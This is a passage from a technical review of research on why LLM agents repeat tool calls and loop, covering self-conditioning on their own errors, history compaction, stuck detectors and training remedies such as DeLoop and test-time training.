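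They defined a loop as any sequence of three or more actions that appeared at least twice in the same trial. Unlike TIDE, they did not require the repetition to be immediate or to start from the same state. Loops occurred in about 80% of trials with accurate reports and were about 26% less frequent when 40% of the reports were false. Across the experiment, the correlation between loops and success was −0.69, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

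That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With only four parts to choose from, an agent acting at random for 20 steps would repeat some three-action sequence in about three-quarters of trials. Trials that end early in success leave less time for chance repeats, so successful trials would have fewer loops even if loops did no harm.

The effect of the false reports on success is more convincing, because the researchers controlled the reports directly. Plausibly, an accurate report after a failed move shows the same state as before and gives the model little reason to choose differently, while a false report changes the text and may interrupt the repetition. But false reports could also help by making the agent's choices more random, which is a workable strategy on a puzzle with four parts. Zenkri and Brock present the reduction in loops only as a candidate explanation, and they do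 not interpret the higher success rate as better reasoning. They used GPT-4o for the simulation and o1 for the robot, both old models by 2026, and did not test whether newer models respond the same way.

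## Whether a model's own errors cause further errors

An agent that keeps making mistakes may have reached a hard part of its task, and the mistakes in its history may also make further ones more likely. Researchers cannot separate these explanations by observing ordinary runs, because a hard task can produce both the early errors and the later ones. They have therefore given models made-up histories, varying the number of errors while keeping the task the same. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) used this method and found that a model becomes more likely to err when its visible history contains its own earlier errors, an effect the paper named self-conditioning.

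### Keeping a running total

The task requires almost nothing except looking up numbers and adding them. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, adds its number to a running total and replies with the new total alone. It needs no plan, because the words arrive one at a time, and no outside knowledge, because the dictionary stays in the prompt. With values from the researchers' sample dictionary, three turns could look like this:

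| Turn | Word | Value | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 |

The researchers use a measure called turn accuracy, which checks each turn against the model's own previous answer, so that one error doesn't make every later turn wrong by definition. Suppose the model answers 60 at turn 2, which is wrong, and −4 at turn 3. Turn 3 still counts as correct because 60 minus 64 is −4.

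Sinha and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs. Accuracy on each turn fell as the runs went on, so a small, constant error rate compounding over many turns cannot alone explain the failures. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding them when they did each separately, so the difficulty lay in doing both while keeping track of a running total.

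### Separating length from past errors

Turn accuracy could fall because the text is getting longer or because errors are accumulating in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is lower than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer is correct, length is responsible. If accuracy at turn 100 drops further as the share of wrong answers rises, the errors are responsible for the extra drop, because the length has not changed.

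Both causes contributed. With an error-free history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, though the larger models lost less accuracy. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily further.

Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they became less accurate as the researchers added errors to it. Sinha and colleagues conclude that this effect, called self-conditioning, grows with model size. Part of that growth may only reflect that the largest models started with higher accuracy and so had more to lose.

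### What reduced the effect

Reasoning had the clearest effect. When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers read the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier totals.

There are two possible explanations for why the reasoning models did not self-condition. They receive extra training that rewards correct answers, which may weaken the habit of continuing whatever text came before. The setup also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they had less flawed text to follow. Gemma3 models, which were prompted to work step by step, lacked that training and kept their earlier working in the history, and they continued to self-condition.

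Telling models to check themselves worked less well. At every turn, the prompt included an instruction to verify the last total and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context windows, and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check. Under the self-monitoring explanation, such an instruction should have helped, but here the check was itself a long calculation that the models could get wrong.

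Showing the model only its most recent turns did help, and Gemma3-12B kept going for longer the fewer turns it could see. But this also shortened the text, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing errors alone. The remedy also suits an unusual kind of task. Keeping a running total requires only the last answer and the next word, whereas a programming agent may need an error message from 60 steps earlier.

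### Continuing a flawed record

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from training, much of which consists of predicting the next piece of text from the text before it. After a long series of correct totals, the most likely continuation is another correct total, but many errors in the series make another error more likely. The same tendency allows a model to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at this, which may be why increasing model size did not reduce the effect. The experiment supports this explanation but does not establish it, because the researchers changed the text a model read and did not examine its internal workings.

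When a model keeps a running total, its earlier errors make it more likely to make new ones. The new errors usually can't be copies of its last answer, because the total changes at nearly every turn. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied literal copying in *Pigeonholing*. They asked a model the same question several times and inserted the same wrong answer after each request, as though the model had given it. They then asked once more, without commenting on the earlier answers.

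On 43 geometry problems, wrong answers in the history reduced the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%. A more direct test of copying used four-option science questions and seven open models with 2 billion to 9 billion parameters. After ten planted copies of a wrong answer, between 75% and 99% of the models' own wrong answers were that same option, compared with about 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The planted answers were chosen at random, so the models were not just repeating mistakes they already tended to make.

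Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, although the researchers limited its reasoning to 2,048 tokens. Stronger evidence that reasoning is not a complete cure comes from Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 reasoning models a problem together with an incorrect draft solution, and instructed them to verify the draft before writing their own. These are average accuracies for four of the models across four sets of competition mathematics problems, 60 problems in all:

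| Model | No draft | One incorrect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

Qwen3-32B is from the same family as the models that reasoning protected in the running-total task. The results may differ because a wrong total is a single number that a model can ignore by adding up the values again, whereas a wrong draft contains an argument that the model has to read in order to check. In a number puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, the solutions that models wrote after seeing an incorrect draft resembled it more closely than the solutions they wrote without a draft did.

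The losses for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are small enough that, on 60 problems, they could be due to chance. The strongest reasoning models of late 2025 therefore seem to have been much less vulnerable on this kind of task, and possibly not vulnerable at all.

### When the model learns that it was wrong

In the running-total task, the model is not told when an answer is wrong, and the next word arrives the same way whether or not the last total was correct. The experiment shows that visible errors lead to more errors. It cannot show that a model ignores feedback, so it does not cover an agent that repeats a command after receiving an error message.

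Cheng and colleagues came closer to that situation by labelling the draft as incorrect and warning the model not to copy it. The open models still did substantially worse than with no draft on most of the tests. The researchers also separately examined attempts in which the model itself had judged the draft to be wrong. The Nemotron models, a family of open reasoning models from Nvidia, partly recovered on these and sometimes did better than without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy. It could identify the draft as wrong and still fail to solve the problem, which resembles the case of monitoring without control.

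A label of this kind marks an error without identifying what is wrong. Error messages are often more specific, and Gumaan's small models made some use of them. In tests on repairing short Python programs, the error message slightly reduced the probability of writing the failed program again. As with failed tool calls, copying had a far stronger effect, typically about 61 times as large. The problem was milder in larger models because they copied less, not because they made better use of the message. This is consistent with the finding that greater size does not prevent self-conditioning, because reproducing a particular failed program and making a fresh arithmetic error are different behaviours.

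### One wrong number carried forward

A past error can also do harm without making new errors more frequent. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, showed this with Qwen3-8B, which worked through a ledger of 400 records with reasoning turned off. For each record, the model had to update a count of the records so far, copy a code, add two numbers, and mark the record as a duplicate if its code had appeared earlier. Serval scored the four tasks separately and left the model's own answers in its history.

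Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse. The chance of a first duplicate error was 0.19% per step before step 200 and 1.1% per step after it. Errors in copying and adding stayed near 0.4% per step, and the counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. In the late duplicate errors, the model either missed repeats of codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier or wrongly marked new codes as duplicates, which it did once before step 200 and 39 times after it. It did not get worse at recognising codes it had seen 5 or 40 steps before.

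Past errors do not seem to explain all of this decline. When Serval counted only the steps up to a run's first error of any kind, duplicate errors still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Eight errors are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that a long history can impair recognition even without mistakes in it.

Serval then planted a mistake in the counter by making the count in the model's history 10 too high around step 100. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. Under the scoring rule of the running-total experiment, each later count would be correct, because the model always added one to the previous count. So this is a single error that persisted, closer to a false belief than to self-conditioning.

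With a reminder of the true count before every record, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. A single reminder was less reliable in a harder version, where Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record and gave one reminder after the first counting error. Of the 15 runs with an error, 8 returned to the correct count for at least five steps, but 4 of those later miscounted again. No counting errors occurred in the harder version when the reminder came before every record.

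A scaffold could supply reminders like this for facts it can track exactly, such as how many times an agent has run a command, but it usually can't independently check whether the agent's explanation of a bug is correct. The results also come from one small model without reasoning. In the same family, duplicate errors were about 8 times rarer at 14 billion parameters and 28 times rarer at 32 billion, so current agents probably have much less trouble with a ledger of this length.

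### Errors that remain in the environment

Removing errors from an agent's history should help if visible errors cause more errors, but it can be dangerous because the effects of the agent's actions remain. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using two recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents had to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan, using tools to find the right value for each square. The researchers took 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value, stopped each one after the error, edited its history, and let one of the two models continue. They then scored up to three of the squares that still needed a correct value, often including the one with the error.

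| History that the model received | Scored squares correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Original, with the error visible | 50.1% |
| Original, plus a note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| Original, plus a note identifying the error and giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| Altered to show that the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The altered history looked error-free, but the wrong value was still in the grid. Some loss was expected because the model had no reason to return to a square that seemed finished. But most of the loss came from the other squares, which the researchers can't explain. Most runs also ended at the 24-step limit, so some models might have recovered with more steps.

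Most of the truthful note's benefit came from stating the correct value. In a further test, a note that gave only this value raised the score by 11.7 percentage points, compared with 16.5 for the full note. A note that identified the error without giving the correct value had no clear effect. Feedback may therefore fail because the agent doesn't know what to do instead, even if it accepts that it was wrong.

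This experiment shows that current models depend on their history for information about the environment. It does not measure self-conditioning in current agents, which would require comparing two runs with a correct grid, one with a corrected history and one with errors left in the history. In a second test, with simulated applications, Pakhomov and colleagues changed the message that reported whether the agent's last change to a database had succeeded. When the change had not taken effect, the two models completed 45% of tasks after a true report of failure and 28% after a false report of success. A scaffold that hides failures to prevent the agent from copying them could therefore remove information the agent would have used.

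### Growing predictability before a loop

Repeated wrong answers in the history also made models more confident, as repeated actions did in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. Nam and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each four-option question and measured the entropy of those answers on a scale from 0, when the model always gives the same answer, to 2. For Gemma2-9B, average entropy was 0.86 with no earlier answers, 0.46 after two copies of a wrong answer, 0.20 after five and 0 after ten.

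Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, found that the entropy of command-line agents' actions began to fall tens to hundreds of turns before the agents started to loop. The researchers turned this into a warning signal by comparing an agent's recent entropy with that of runs that did not loop. A scaffold could therefore have detected the change before the loop began.

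The timing is consistent with self-conditioning, since each similar action in the history could make the next one more predictable, but it does not establish that self-conditioning is the cause. An agent with no new approaches left to try would also become more predictable, and it might issue many nearly identical commands before the researchers' definition counted them as a loop.

Duan and colleagues tried two remedies on two open models: raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's choices more random, and replacing the history with a summary.

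| Model | Runs with loops, no remedy | Higher temperature | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

The summary preserved accuracy better in strong models. Replacing the visible history with a summary left at least 70% of the loops in both models, and raising the temperature, which leaves the history unchanged, prevented slightly more loops than the summaries did. This suggests that the visible history was not the main cause of the loops, unless the summaries carried the same pattern forward.

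## Whether agents repeat a call they can see they have made

Duan and colleagues tried to break up loops by replacing an agent's history with a summary, but this prevented only a few. Compaction can also add loops because it removes the record of what the agent has already done. Chen and colleagues measured how much repetition compaction adds and how much remains when the agent can still see the record. They then used a method they named DeLoop to train models to repeat themselves less.

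### Counting repeated calls

Under their definition, a loop occurs when an agent makes a tool call it has made before, with the same arguments, and gets the same result. If a_t is the call at step t and o_t is its result, step t is a loop when

(a_t, o_t) = (a_i, o_i) for some earlier step i.

Calls can differ in spacing or argument order and still match, but their results must be identical. The earlier call can be any number of steps back. The loop rate is the share of runs that contain at least one loop, so a run with one repeated call counts the same as a run with twenty. TIDE's loop ratio is a share of steps, so the two figures are not comparable.

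Most of the tests use CodeGym, a collection of coding problems turned into interactive tasks. The agent receives a set of functions to call and has 30 turns to submit an answer. In one task, Qwen3-8B has to count clusters of online servers on a grid, using one function to find an unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. It searches from row 3, column 0, and gets back that same location. After some useful work, it runs the same search twice more, with the same result. The search can't return anything else until the agent marks that server as visited, which it does later in the run.

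Every search in this loop returns a true answer and no error message. The agent's mistake is not acting on the answer.

### How much repetition compaction adds

In the standard setup, the scaffold compacts the history once it passes 4,096 tokens. It keeps the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and has the model summarise everything in between. This raised Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 29.0% to 57.3%. A limit of 2,048 tokens raised it to 64.7%. Most of the other models also looped more:

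| Model | Loop rate with full history | Loop rate with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 61.9% |

The Gemini models had a limit of 1,400 tokens, and their rows cover only the tasks long enough to trigger compaction. Across all 300 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 21.3% to 34.3%. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model whose rate did not change with compaction. It looped in 44% of runs when it could see its full history.

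These limits are tiny compared with the windows of 100,000 tokens or more that coding agents commonly have, so the size of the increase probably doesn't carry over to them. The direction is better supported, because Chen and colleagues also tested the cause directly. They reconstructed 300 histories from 253 tasks, each ending just before Qwen3-8B chose its next action. One version of each history included the agent's last completed call and its result, and the other left them out. They sampled the next action eight times from each version. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the history included the call and its result, and in 48.8% when it didn't.

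The test is harsher than real compaction, which keeps the latest messages and summarises older ones. It also leaves the agent with roughly the same text it had when it first chose the call, as deleting a failed call did in Gumaan's experiments. A second test avoids the first of these problems. The researchers took 150 points where compacted agents had repeated a call, restored the full history, then removed only the record of the earlier call, however old it was. Removing that record raised the chance of a repeat from 16.5% to 53.3%. Both results support the scaffold explanation, which OpenAI also applied to its ARC-AGI-3 scores.

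The CodeGym results seem to conflict with Gumaan's finding that a failed call in the history makes a model more likely to write it again. The difference may lie in where the call came from. Gumaan gave the models a faulty call that they had been unlikely to write, so adding it mainly gave them text to copy. In CodeGym, the agent chose the call itself. Qwen3-8B chose it in 73.7% of samples before running it for the first time, so its preference for the call had plenty of room to fall once the call was in the history. Qwen3-8B is also several times larger than Gumaan's largest model, and larger models copied less.

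Compaction affects newer models too. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) compared full and compacted histories with GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3, running each setting three times. Smaller context limits added steps and lowered the average success rate. The models' consistency across attempts fell much more than their ability to solve a task at all. A small number of compactions caused the severe damage, and most did little harm.

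### Repeating a call that is still in view

Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of its runs even with the full history, so the scaffold can't explain those loops. It also can't fully explain the loops in the compacted runs. In 25.2% of those runs, the agent repeated a call whose full text was still in its context. In another 32.1%, every call it repeated had already been summarised. Compaction therefore seems to have added loops on summarised calls to the loops that already happened without it.

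A background rate of 29% may look inconsistent with the 3.3% chance of repeating a visible call, but small chances add up. If an agent had a 3.3% chance of a repeat at each of 12 steps, roughly the average length of a full-history run, the share of runs with at least one repeat would be

1 − (1 − 0.033)¹² ≈ 33%.

The real chance of a loop rose during the run. With the full history, loops made up 2.3% of the first five steps and 13.9% of steps 16 to 20. Only unfinished runs reach step 16, and those are probably the harder ones, so length probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

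The record does seem to lose influence as the history grows, though. At the 150 points where compacted agents had looped, the researchers also tested what the agent would have done right after first making the call. With the record present both times, it repeated the call in 4.9% of samples right after the first call and in 16.5% later in the run. The agent was still using the record to some extent, since it repeated the call in 51.7% of samples at 80 other points, where the same call had already returned a different result and trying again was reasonable.

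If agents loop because they lose track of what they have done, a list of past calls should help. Chen and colleagues tried several ways of keeping one:

| What the scaffold kept | Loop rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| Retrieval memory | 42.7% | 27.7% |
| Summary with a trace of every call | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| Summary with warnings about past actions | 54.0% | 24.0% |
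| Standard summary | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Summary with a ledger of actions tried | 62.7% | 23.3% |

Most of these figures come from a single pass over 300 tasks, so differences of about five points could be due to chance. The ledgers and traces clearly did not bring the loop rate close to the full-history level. Retrieval memory, which stores old material and retrieves parts of it later, closed about half the gap, so better scaffolding helps somewhat.

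A plausible reason is that a list of past calls doesn't include the next step. On the server grid, a perfect record would show that the agent had already searched from row 3, but the agent would still have to work out that it needed to mark the server. Pakhomov and colleagues similarly found that pointing out an agent's error without giving the correct value had no clear effect. The wording of the record is unlikely to be the reason, because in a separate test a one-line statement of the earlier call and its result worked almost as well as the original text.

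The newest evidence that agents repeat actions with the answer in view comes from *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,514 tasks that required finding answers in files, databases and web pages. Its form of compaction rewrites a short working memory after every step, far more often than most scaffolds compact. With this compaction, repeated actions became more common in both strong and weak models.

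Compaction affected GPT-5.5 the most. On a question about which of four stock exchanges had the highest average market value among mining firms, GPT-5.5 normally answered in five to seven calls. With compaction, it recorded the same answer by its ninth call and then spent about 300 more actions verifying it. In one of the five sets of tasks, 42% of its runs with compaction reached 100 calls, while none did without it. Across GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, 81% of repeated actions were checks of a value still in the working memory.

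These repeats don't fit neatly under either the scaffold or the self-monitoring explanation, because compaction triggered them even though the value the agent was checking survived it. Min and colleagues found a related problem at the end of tasks. They resampled the final decision of compacted runs with different versions of the history. With a summary limited to 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples, compared with 66.6% when it had the full history. A summary can apparently preserve an answer and still leave the model less likely to treat the task as finished.

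### Why looping runs fail more often

In all six Qwen and Gemini models that Chen and colleagues compared, runs with loops failed more often than runs without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the widest gap, failing 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others. Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its looping runs and 68% of the others.

Loops could cause failures by using up an agent's turns. But hard tasks also take longer, and longer runs have more opportunities for a repeat, as in the Wikipedia games. Even with its full history, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 21.3% of all tasks and in 33.1% of those that were long enough to trigger compaction when run separately.

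Another comparison strengthens this doubt. Some repeated calls return something new because the agent has changed the environment since the first call. With full history, these repeats were more strongly associated with failure than loops were. In Qwen3-8B's runs, the odds of failing (failures divided by successes) were 2.00 times as high with such a repeat as without one, compared with 1.62 times for loops. Repeats that supply new information should do less harm than loops, so both kinds may partly be signs of a long and difficult run.

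### Blocking, reminding and reflecting

A scaffold can attack repetition without changing the model. The simplest method is to refuse duplicate calls. Chen and colleagues' blocker doesn't run a call the agent has already made, and returns the earlier result with a warning. Other remedies wait for a stuck detector, a program that looks for repetition in the history, and then end the run, remind the agent or ask it to criticise its own approach. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with compaction, with DeLoop for comparison:

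| Remedy | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Duplicate blocker | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| End the run when stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| Reminder when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| Reflection when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| DeLoop training | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

The blocker's low loop rate is misleading because refused calls never run and so aren't counted. In 71.3% of tasks, the agent still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. It generated each of those calls in full, received the warning, and often proposed another duplicate.

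Gumaan blocked repetition earlier, while the model was writing the call. If the model has written all but the last token of a call that already failed, the method prevents it from choosing that last token. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, repeats fell from 31% of failed actions to 8%, but the share of tasks solved stayed at 42%. The model wrote different calls, but they were no more successful.

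The loop rate is also a poor measure of the three remedies that wait for a detector, because by the time there is enough repetition for the detector to react, the run already counts as looping. The other two columns are more informative, and they show no benefit. Ending stuck runs saved about two steps per task but also ended some runs that would otherwise have solved their tasks.

Stuck detectors are nevertheless common, partly because they limit the cost of a run that isn't making progress. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has one switched on by default. It flags an agent that takes the same action and gets the same result four times, gets errors from the same action three times, or alternates between two actions for six cycles. It can then halt the run. The detector compares the model's written thought as well as the command, so an agent that rephrases its reasoning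 each time might avoid being flagged.

The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) detects repeated calls by comparing only the tool and its arguments across the last 20 calls. Its developers added this check after agents kept trying to read a file that didn't exist. Because the check doesn't compare results, it can also flag an agent that is correctly monitoring a long job. When it finds a loop, it therefore offers a choice between allowing the call and stopping.

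Reminders worked better in *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs genetic sequencing software. A reminder fired 14 times and stopped the loop in 12 cases. The model had usually finished its work but kept repeating a tool call, so the next step was clear and the scaffold made it write a summary. An agent stuck in the middle of a problem rarely has such an obvious next step.

The larger trial by Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, resembles that harder case. They gave three newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 90 software bugs to fix and tested four kinds of live assistance, from a short reminder to advice from a second model. Repeated calls triggered the assistance 164 times. The agent stopped repeating calls after 80 of those interventions, but later started again in 60 of the 80 cases. Without assistance, the models fixed 101 of 270 bugs, counting each bug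 once per model. With it, they fixed between 99 and 105, depending on the kind.

Reflection has a stronger reputation, which goes back to *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). Its agent did tasks in the same simulated household that TIDE uses. If the agent took the same action and got the same response more than three times, or used more than 30 actions, it stopped and wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong. The researchers then reset the household and let it try again with up to three of these reflections in its prompt. Over repeated trials it completed 130 of 134 tasks. An agent given the same resets but no reflections stopped improving after six or seven trials.

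This success is compatible with the poor result for reflection in CodeGym because the two agents reflected under different conditions. Chen and colleagues had the agent reflect and continue in the same run, with its flawed history and whatever turns remained. Shinn and colleagues' agent got a new history, a reset environment and several more attempts. The comparison with the agent that didn't reflect shows that the written accounts helped, but their benefit may have depended on the fresh start. Needing to restart also limits where the method applies, because an agent that has already sent an email or changed a customer's database can't simply undo those actions.

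### Training on the agent's own recoveries

DeLoop changes the model's weights before it starts a task, and they stay fixed during the run. Its training examples come from runs in which the agent repeated a call and later did something else:

1. The agent works through training tasks with compaction, and a program marks every loop.
2. For each loop, the program saves the history just before the repeated call. The repeated call becomes the rejected action.
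3. The program looks later in the same run for the first action that is neither a loop nor the same call. This becomes the preferred action. If there isn't one, the program discards the example.
4. Training makes the preferred action more likely relative to the rejected one, given the saved history.

In the server example, the repeated search is the rejected action and marking the server at 3,0 is the preferred one. No person or second model has to judge the actions, and the run doesn't have to succeed. Of the 8,000 pairs used for Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from failed runs.

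The final step uses direct preference optimisation, a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. For a history x, preferred action y⁺ and rejected action y⁻, it minimises

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]).

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The constant β, set to 0.05, controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls when the preferred action gains probability relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. In the training logs, the preferred actions became slightly less likely and the repeated calls far less likely.

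Each model trained on pairs from its own runs and then worked on new tasks with compaction:

| Model | Loop rate before and after training | Tasks solved before and after training | Tasks solved by the untrained model with full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 54.0% |
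| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 46.7% |

At 14 and 32 billion parameters, training reversed most of the drop in success that compaction had caused. The larger model also improved when it had its full history, from 46.3% to 51.3%, so the benefit wasn't limited to compensating for lost records.

After training, Qwen3-8B repeated itself less but did not solve noticeably more tasks. Chen and colleagues examined what it did at 250 points where an untrained agent had looped. The trained model repeated the call in 6.0% of cases, down from 15.6%. It took the action that had originally ended the loop in roughly a fifth of cases, about as often as before. But it submitted a final answer in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%. Some training pairs encourage this directly, because the original loop in those pairs ended when the agent submitted an answer.

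Answering earlier did not lower the trained model's success rate on the 164 tasks where it averaged four steps or fewer. It solved 30.1% of runs in an average of 2.7 steps, while the untrained model solved the same share in 13.0. The untrained model's extra steps took time and computing power without improving the results, and the smaller model apparently could not have used them more productively.

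The improvement is only partly due to shorter runs having fewer opportunities to loop. Even between the sixth and tenth steps, loops fell from 22.3% of Qwen3-8B's steps to 4.1%. But the training also made the model more reluctant to repeat calls in general. When repeating a call was reasonable because its result had changed before, the trained model repeated it in 36.1% of samples, down from 51.7%.

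The results also allow a rough test of whether loops cause failure. For Qwen3-8B, runs with loops had a failure rate 17.2 percentage points higher than other runs, and training removed loops from 51.2% of runs. If loops caused that whole difference, success should have risen by 0.512 × 17.2, or about 9 points, but it rose by 0.8. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation gives an expected rise of 7.1 points, and the actual rise was 7.2.

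The match at 14 billion parameters is less convincing than it looks. The trained model's score comes from one pass over 300 tasks, so it could be off by several points. Training may also have improved the model's choices in ways unrelated to loops. For Qwen3-8B, at least, most of the association between loops and failure seems to come from something other than the loops themselves, such as task difficulty.

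## Whether updating a model's weights during a task stops the repetition

DeLoop's training ends before a task begins. If the fixed-weights explanation is right, training the model during a task should reduce repetition too. *No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tries this with a method called agentic test-time training (aTTT). The method raised success rates by up to five percentage points and worked better when repeated text counted for less in the training.

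### Training in the middle of a run

Every five steps, the method trains the model on a short piece of text from the current run. The researchers tested three kinds of text: the agent's latest reasoning and action, the environment's latest response, and a note the model writes about its progress so far. The training raises the probability that the model gives this text, but includes no signal of whether the text describes progress or a mistake.

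The training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model, and leaves the original weights as they were. Each run has its own adapter, which accumulates changes until the run ends and then resets, so the agent carries nothing over to its next task. With this training, 140 household tasks took 28.3 minutes instead of 14.6.

### How a stuck agent trains itself to stay stuck

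An agent that updates its weights during a task trains partly on text it wrote itself. That text contains new places, objects and results while the agent is exploring, but becomes repetitive once the agent is stuck. Training on the repeated text makes the model more likely to write it again, and the new copy goes into the next round of training. Self-conditioning works in a similar way through the visible history, but here the errors also change the weights, so deleting them from the history would not undo those changes.

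The researchers looked for this problem by comparing each new training text with every earlier one from the same run:

overlap = (distinct words in both texts) / (distinct words in either text).

Repetition was measured as the highest overlap. When Qwen3.5-9B trained on its own reasoning and actions, repetition rose early in failed runs and stayed high, while in successful runs the model kept producing new text.

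A simple remedy is to skip any training text that overlaps too much with an earlier one. But a mostly repeated text can still contain something new, such as the name of an object the agent has just found. aTTT therefore keeps the text and reduces the influence of its repeated parts. It minimises

L = −(1/n) × Σ w_j log p(x_j), with w_j = max(0.05, 1 / (1 + f_j)),

where p(x_j) is the probability the model gives to token j after reading the tokens before it, and n is the number of tokens. To find f_j, the method takes every three-token sequence that includes token j and counts how often each has appeared in the run's earlier training texts. The highest count is f_j. A new token has a weight of 1, and a token from a phrase that has appeared three times has a weight of 1/4.

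In failed runs, training without this adjustment moved the model's probabilities much further from their original values than aTTT did.

### Which models gained

The researchers tested aTTT in AlfWorld, the simulated household that TIDE also uses, and on 150 real software issues from SWE-Bench Lite. The ranges in the table cover the three kinds of training text.

| Model and tasks | No training | Training with equal weights | aTTT |
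|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, AlfWorld | 1.9% | 2.1–4.5% | 3.6–4.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B, AlfWorld | 22.4% | 21.7–25.5% | 24.3–26.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, AlfWorld | 50.7% | 51.0–53.1% | 54.3–55.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-Bench Lite | 35.6% | Not reported | 38.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SWE-Bench Lite | 57.8% | Not reported | 62.7% |

Qwen3.5-4B still failed almost every task. It was also the most repetitive of the three models in AlfWorld, repeating its previous action 71% of the time, and 30% of its actions were not readable commands. It probably repeated itself because it was unable to do the tasks, which training on its own attempts could not fix. Qwen3.5-27B was already fairly stable in AlfWorld and gained nothing there. On SWE-Bench Lite, where its training text was about six times as repetitive as in AlfWorld, it solved about seven more issues out of 150.

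aTTT beat training with equal weights in all nine AlfWorld comparisons, by an average of two points. Skipping the same number of updates at random did not match the benefit of skipping repetitive ones, so the improvement came from more than training less often. But training with equal weights scored below no training in only two of the nine comparisons, each time by less than a point. The self-training loop seems to have cost these agents part of a possible gain more often than it made them worse.

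It is less clear how much aTTT reduced repetition. The researchers compared repetition in games that the agent failed without training and completed with aTTT. In these games, overlap rose above 80% without training, while with aTTT it stayed lower and fell as the agent finished. This choice of games favours aTTT, because an agent that completes a task is unlikely to have spent most of the run in a loop. It also leaves out games that the agent failed both with and without aTTT.

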